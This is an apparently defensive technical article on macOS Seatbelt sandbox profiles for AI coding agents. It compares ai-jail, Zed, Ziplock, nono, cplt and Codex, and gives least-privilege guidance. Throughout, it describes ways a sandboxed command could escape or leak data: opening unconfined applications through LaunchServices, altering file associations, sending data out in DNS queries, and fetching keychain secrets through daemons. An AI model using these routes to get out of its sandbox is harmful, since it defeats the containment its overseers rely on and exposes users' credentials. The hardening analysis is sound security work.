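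#### ai-jail

ai-jail is an open-source program that runs a coding agent under sandbox-exec on a Mac. Version 0.8.3, from April 2026, had a deny-default profile, but one rule allowed mach-lookup without a filter, so a command could look up any service. That rule stayed in place even in lockdown mode, the strictest setting, which blocked all network connections and nearly all file writing. A command in lockdown couldn't make those changes itself, but it could still look for a service that would make them.

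The profile had no rule for lsopen or Apple events, so the default denied both. This should have stopped the ordinary ways of opening an application. But the profile let a command look up the service that handles launch requests, and it isn't clear that macOS checks lsopen when a process messages that service directly.

A deny-default line at the top of a profile is weak evidence that the profile is restrictive, because the default applies only to operations that no other rule covers. One of ai-jail's tests checked only for this line.

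ai-jail has since reversed its policy. From version 1.18.0, released in mid-August 2026, ai-jail blocks communication with host services on macOS unless the user turns it on. A single switch covers Mach services, hardware drivers and other links to outside processes, according to the version 1.19.0 guide to ai-jail, so a user whose tool needs one service apparently has to expose far more. A project's own settings file can't turn the switch on unless the user has marked its folder as trusted. The notes for version 1.20.0, from late August, mention no further change to the Mach rules.

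An allow-default profile is weaker than the old ai-jail profile because it also permits lsopen and Apple events unless a rule forbids them. Google's coding tool Antigravity used an allow-default profile, and Lisichkin (2026) reported for Pillar Security in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1* that a process could escape it through LaunchServices.

#### Zed

Zed is a code editor with a built-in agent. In a development branch, its terminal sandbox also began with an unfiltered mach-lookup rule. On 8 March 2026, *Tighten macOS Seatbelt sandbox permissions* (Feldman, 2026) replaced that rule with 24 exact names and two patterns. Feldman grouped them by function, such as logging or name resolution, and explained each group's purpose in a comment. These comments help later reviewers check whether the reasons still hold, which is much harder with a bare list.

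Feldman included the LaunchServices group to support the "open" command. This exposes the LaunchServices daemons, but "open" should still fail because the profile has no lsopen rule.

One of the patterns permits every service whose name begins with `com.apple.lsd.`. This includes `com.apple.lsd.modifydb`, which another project, Ziplock, denies because a process could use it to change which application opens a type of file. The user might then double-click a document and start a program that the sandboxed command had chosen.

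The security group contains `com.apple.security.authtrampoline`, whose name matches the helper macOS uses to run a program with administrator rights after the user enters a password. Checking a certificate doesn't require this helper, and the entry is easy to overlook because one comment covers the whole group.

The profile also permits the network services whether or not the command has network access, so a command with its network turned off could still use the system's name-resolution daemon to look up an internet address. The daemon sends its own queries, and the name in a query can contain data.

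A later version of the branch's profile, *sandbox_macos.rs*, kept the same list of services, but Zed shipped a stricter sandbox. Version 1.14.2, dated 5 August in Zed's *Releases* (2026), introduced it for the agent's terminal commands and turned it on by default. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, commands can reach a list of services that developer tools need, but not LaunchServices, launchd, the clipboard or audio capture. A process needs launchd to look up any service, so the launchd restriction presumably means that commands can't start jobs through it.

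The difference may reflect who uses each sandbox. Feldman wrote the March profile for terminal shells, where a person might reasonably type "open". An agent running a test suite needs that command less.

#### Ziplock

Ziplock sandboxes the whole Claude Code process, not only the commands it runs. As of May 2026, it permitted about 80 services by name and allowed lsopen. Its README doesn't record earlier versions of the list, so it is unclear whether it has grown or shrunk.

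Ziplock allows lsopen so that developers can build a Mac application and open it, and so that Claude Code can open a browser for sign-in. The README describes two protections, neither of which is reliable. The first is that the opened application runs under its own App Sandbox, but the application's developer decides whether it uses one, and here Claude may have written the application. The second is that any web address passes through Ziplock's filter for malicious sites. That filter is part of a proxy that Ziplock's profile forces only sandboxed processes to use, and launchd starts the browser outside Ziplock's sandbox.

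Ziplock is unusually open about its trade-offs and lists lsopen among the things it doesn't block. But its comparison with other tools gives Ziplock's "escape hatch" as "None", which is true only in the sense that Claude Code has no option for turning Ziplock off. Because lsopen is allowed, a command can still get around the sandbox by having an unconfined application opened.

The README also reports that launchservicesd now discards all the environment variables a sandboxed program supplies when it opens an application, a change that bears on Waisberg's flaws. As a result, tests that Xcode runs inside an application hang under Ziplock, because the application never receives the variable that identifies the test session. The application still opens outside the caller's profile, but if the report is accurate, Apple has replaced its list of forbidden variables with a near-complete ban.

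### What each permission exposes

The table covers the most common functions in these profiles. Entries marked "Inferred" are conclusions drawn from how a service works. The other entries are based on a project's code or documentation, or on the research described in earlier sections. The last column is a judgement about command-line development.

| Function | Service or Seatbelt operation | What fails without it | What it exposes | Needed |
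|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and group lookup | `com.apple.system.opendirectoryd.libinfo`; for groups, `com.apple.system.opendirectoryd.membership` | Programs can't find the account's name or home folder | Details of accounts on the Mac (inferred) | Always for users, sometimes for groups |
| Logging | `com.apple.logd`, `com.apple.logd.events`, `com.apple.system.logger` | Messages don't reach the system log (inferred) | Misleading log entries (inferred) | Sometimes |
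| Preferences | `com.apple.cfprefsd.agent`, `com.apple.cfprefsd.daemon`; user-preference-read | Programs may miss their settings, though Apple's library can sometimes read the files itself | Other programs' settings, which may be private (inferred) | Sometimes |
| Name resolution | `com.apple.dnssd.service`, `com.apple.SystemConfiguration.DNSConfiguration` | Programs can't find servers by name | Queries that another process sends and that can contain data (inferred) | Sometimes |
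| Certificate checking | `com.apple.trustd.agent` | Many Go programs can't verify servers | A possible path for data to leave | Sometimes |
| Keychain | `com.apple.SecurityServer`, `com.apple.secd`, `com.apple.security.keychaind` | Programs can't read or save stored credentials | Passwords and sign-in tokens | Rarely |
| Clipboard | `com.apple.pasteboard.1` | Copy and paste commands | Whatever the user last copied; a command could also replace it | Rarely |
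| Opening applications | lsopen, with `com.apple.coreservices.quarantine-resolver` and other LaunchServices lookups | The "open" command and browser sign-in | Programs running outside the profile | Rarely |
| Apple events | appleevent-send, with `com.apple.coreservices.appleevents` | Scripts that control other applications | Whatever the controlled application can do, subject to TCC | Rarely |

"Always" means a profile for general development should include the service from the start, because ordinary tools look up the current user in many places, though a particular program may never need it.

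A list of Mach services covers only part of this access. *Seatbelt Sandboxer*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, includes a profile that allows name resolution through a network rule for a Unix socket rather than a Mach lookup. A profile that omits the name-resolution services but permits that socket may still let a command send queries.

Some projects make the rarer permissions optional. By default, cplt, an open-source sandbox for GitHub Copilot and other agents, blocks the agent from opening web addresses in the browser but allows clipboard access, which the user can disable. Denying clipboard access by default would be safer for an unattended agent, because people often copy passwords and the agent rarely needs to paste anything.

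### How a keychain permission exposes secrets

The keychain is macOS's encrypted store for passwords, keys and sign-in tokens. A profile can stop a process from reading the keychain's files, but most programs instead request items from a daemon, which opens the file, decrypts the item and returns it.

If the profile lets the sandboxed process look up the daemon, the process can send it a Mach message and receive the secret in the reply. The kernel still enforces every file rule correctly and no program starts outside the sandbox, so a test that looks only for unsandboxed processes would miss this.

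#### Denying the keychain by name

nono, a sandboxing library, shows how much work it takes to block this in a profile that permits Mach lookups in general. Version 0.38.0 has a deny-default profile, but it allows all Mach lookups and then denies five services. Two are names for the older keychain daemon. The third, `com.apple.security.keychaind`, is on the list because Apple moved older keychain functions to a new daemon in macOS 13, where the first two rules didn't cover them. The fourth, `com.apple.secd`, handles newer items and iCloud Keychain. The fifth displays keychain permission dialogs and could fetch a credential for the process if the user approved.

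With this design, an Apple update that introduces a new service name can expose the keychain until someone notices it. A profile that permits only listed services would fail more safely, because the update would break a sign-in tool instead of exposing the keychain.

nono removes all five denials if the user gives the process access to a main keychain database file. This is deliberate, since some tools need the keychain to renew a login. But a user who thinks they are permitting access to one file is also permitting five services.

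#### Why some agents need it

Ziplock and cplt confine the agent itself, so both allow access to the keychain, which Claude Code uses for its login and Copilot uses to store its token. Ziplock's README warns that the values of secrets are accessible, not only their names, and advises users not to run it with credentials they wouldn't trust the model with.

Codex and Claude Code's built-in sandbox confine only commands, which don't need access to the login. Confining the whole agent protects against more of the agent's own tools, but it may put the agent's credentials inside the same boundary as the code the agent runs.

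Deciding whether to grant a service is harder when it has several uses. Ziplock identifies `com.apple.SecurityServer` as the service that makes keychain secrets accessible, and nono denies it for that reason. Codex permits it along with network access, for secure connections. Some Codex commands with network access may therefore be able to request keychain items, at least on versions of macOS where this service still handles them. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this. OpenAI could test it by storing a dummy password in the keychain and trying to read it from a sandboxed command with network access.

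Access to the keychain service doesn't guarantee access to every secret. Microsoft's *macOS Platform APIs* notes that the keychain controls access separately for each process, so an item saved by one program isn't automatically available to another. This probably protects a browser's passwords better than a developer tool's tokens. If a general interpreter such as Node.js saved the token, a hostile script running in the same interpreter may look to the keychain like the token's owner.

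The danger of keychain access also depends on what else the profile permits. A command that also has internet access can send out a stolen token immediately. Ziplock's filter blocks known malicious sites, but according to its README, data could still leave through legitimate ones such as GitHub. A command without internet access could still write the token into a project file that the user later publishes.

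### Building a list from denials

When a lookup is refused, the kernel logs the name of the missing service, which the program's own error often omits. In *Starting a VM from a macOS sandbox for AI agents*, a developer tried to start a virtual machine with a tool called Lima. Lima reported only a general error from Apple's virtualisation system, and the developer's first searches of the system log found nothing.

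The developer then tried to read a file that the profile was known to block. That denial showed up, so the search was working. Restarting the virtual machine then revealed a refused mach-lookup. Testing the search this way is a good habit, because an empty result can mean either that Seatbelt refused nothing or that the search was wrong.

The symptoms of missing permissions vary. Trail of Bits lists a hanging program as a sign that communication permissions are missing. In *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that every sandboxed command ended immediately with no output. The default shell, zsh, had tried to read hardware information that the profile didn't allow, so adding Mach services would not have helped.

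#### Why not permit everything in the log

The log records what a program tried to do, which may be more than it needed. Apple's libraries routinely contact many services, and a program often works without them. For example, Chromium's helpers can read their settings without cfprefsd, but a maintainer who relied on the log alone would allow access to it.

The log also doesn't show whether a request is legitimate or hostile. If a maintainer records denials while a compromised package is running, the package's requests appear beside those of the test suite, and copying every name into the profile would allow the requests the sandbox had just blocked. Even without an attacker, if the test suite opens its report in a browser, copying the names would add the LaunchServices services to a profile meant for running tests.

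Trail of Bits recommends starting with a deny-default profile, then testing and adjusting it until the program works. This approach is sound, but if the program hangs, Trail of Bits suggests adding a mach-lookup rule with no filter, which would probably fix the program but also let it look up every service on the Mac. A rule that allows only the exact service named in the denial is a better starting point.

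A more careful process would be:

1. Reproduce the failure with a small, trusted test, and confirm that the test passes outside the sandbox.
2. Find the denials that occurred at the moment of failure.
3. Permit one service by its exact name and run the test again.
4. Remove the rule if the result doesn't change.
5. If the rule is necessary, record which program needs it and why, and keep the test.

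It is especially important to remove additions that didn't fix the problem, because a program that gets past one refusal may run into another. A maintainer who adds a service name after each refusal and never tests without the earlier ones can end up granting several permissions when the program needed only the last.

Narrow grants also matter for rules that don't involve Mach services. In version 1.18.2, ai-jail fixed a fault that had stopped Claude Code from controlling its terminal. The fix permitted access only to the terminal that ai-jail had created for that session. A pattern covering every terminal device would also have worked, but it could have let a command type into the user's other shells.

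#### Testing the permissions

A maintainer needs tests that run inside the sandbox on a Mac. For several releases, ai-jail's automated checks compiled its macOS tests without running them. When version 1.19.3 restored the tests, 26 failed on the first run. The same release added a missing read rule, without which agents installed with the Homebrew package manager on Apple-chip Macs could not start.

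Chromium warns its developers that unit tests don't run in the sandbox, and asks them to test the relevant code thoroughly with the sandbox on. It also requires a review of each new policy. A reviewer can consider whether the tool should be doing something at all, which developers can't learn from the log or a successful test.

### Choosing permissions for a Python project

Suppose an agent has to run a project's Python tests without internet access. The tests read the project, create temporary files and sometimes use several processes, but they don't open applications or use stored passwords. A second version of the agent also has to download packages over HTTPS.

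The permissions below are a starting point based on the documented failures. They would need testing on the versions of macOS and Python that the agent uses.

| Permission | Offline tests | With HTTPS | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start programs in the same sandbox | Yes | Yes | Tests start Python and other tools |
| Read system files, Python and the project | Yes | Yes | Python can't load its libraries otherwise |
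| Write to the project and a private temporary folder | Yes | Yes | Tests create files |
| User lookup through opendirectoryd's libinfo service | Yes | Yes | Codex's experience shows that Python can't find the current user without it |
| Semaphores | If tests share locks between processes | Same | Python's locks failed under Codex without them |
| Connect to a local proxy | No | Yes | The proxy limits which servers a command can reach |
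| Name-resolution services | No | No | The proxy looks up names for the command |
| trustd | No | Only if a necessary tool fails without it | Some tools check certificates through macOS |
| Keychain, clipboard, lsopen and Apple events | No | No | The tasks don't need them |

The offline version needs only one Mach service. It can probably do without the service that locates the user's temporary folder, because the agent can set Python's temporary folder itself. Both Zed and ai-jail supply a private temporary folder this way. The offline version can also reasonably omit the logging and preferences services at first, since ordinary tests print their results and read settings from project files. If a test fails without the preferences service, the maintainer can grant it for that test's command only.

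For HTTPS, the agent should run a proxy outside the sandbox and let commands connect only to the proxy's port, not to every local service. The kernel has to enforce the restriction, because a hostile program can ignore proxy settings. cplt offers this enforcement, but it is off by default.

Commands also don't need name-resolution services, because they give the proxy a server's name and the proxy checks it before looking it up. Tools that don't support proxies will fail, which is acceptable here because allowing direct connections for one tool would let every other command bypass the proxy.

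Many Python programs use their own file of trusted certificate authorities, so they need permission to read that file but not to contact trustd. If a necessary tool uses the macOS certificate system instead, the maintainer could allow trustd only for that tool's commands. The maintainer shouldn't also add `com.apple.SecurityServer` just because other profiles do. If the tool's downloads work with trustd alone, the extra permission would only restore a possible route to the keychain.

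A private package server may require a password. The agent can give the download command a temporary token that works only for that server, instead of allowing access to the keychain. A hostile package could still steal the token, but it couldn't request the user's other credentials from the keychain.

Before using either profile, the maintainer should test what it blocks as well as what it allows. A sandboxed process should be unable to open a harmless application, send it an Apple event, read a dummy keychain item, connect to an XPC service inside one of Apple's frameworks, or reach the internet without going through the proxy. These tests belong in the regular test suite, and the maintainer should rerun them after every macOS update.
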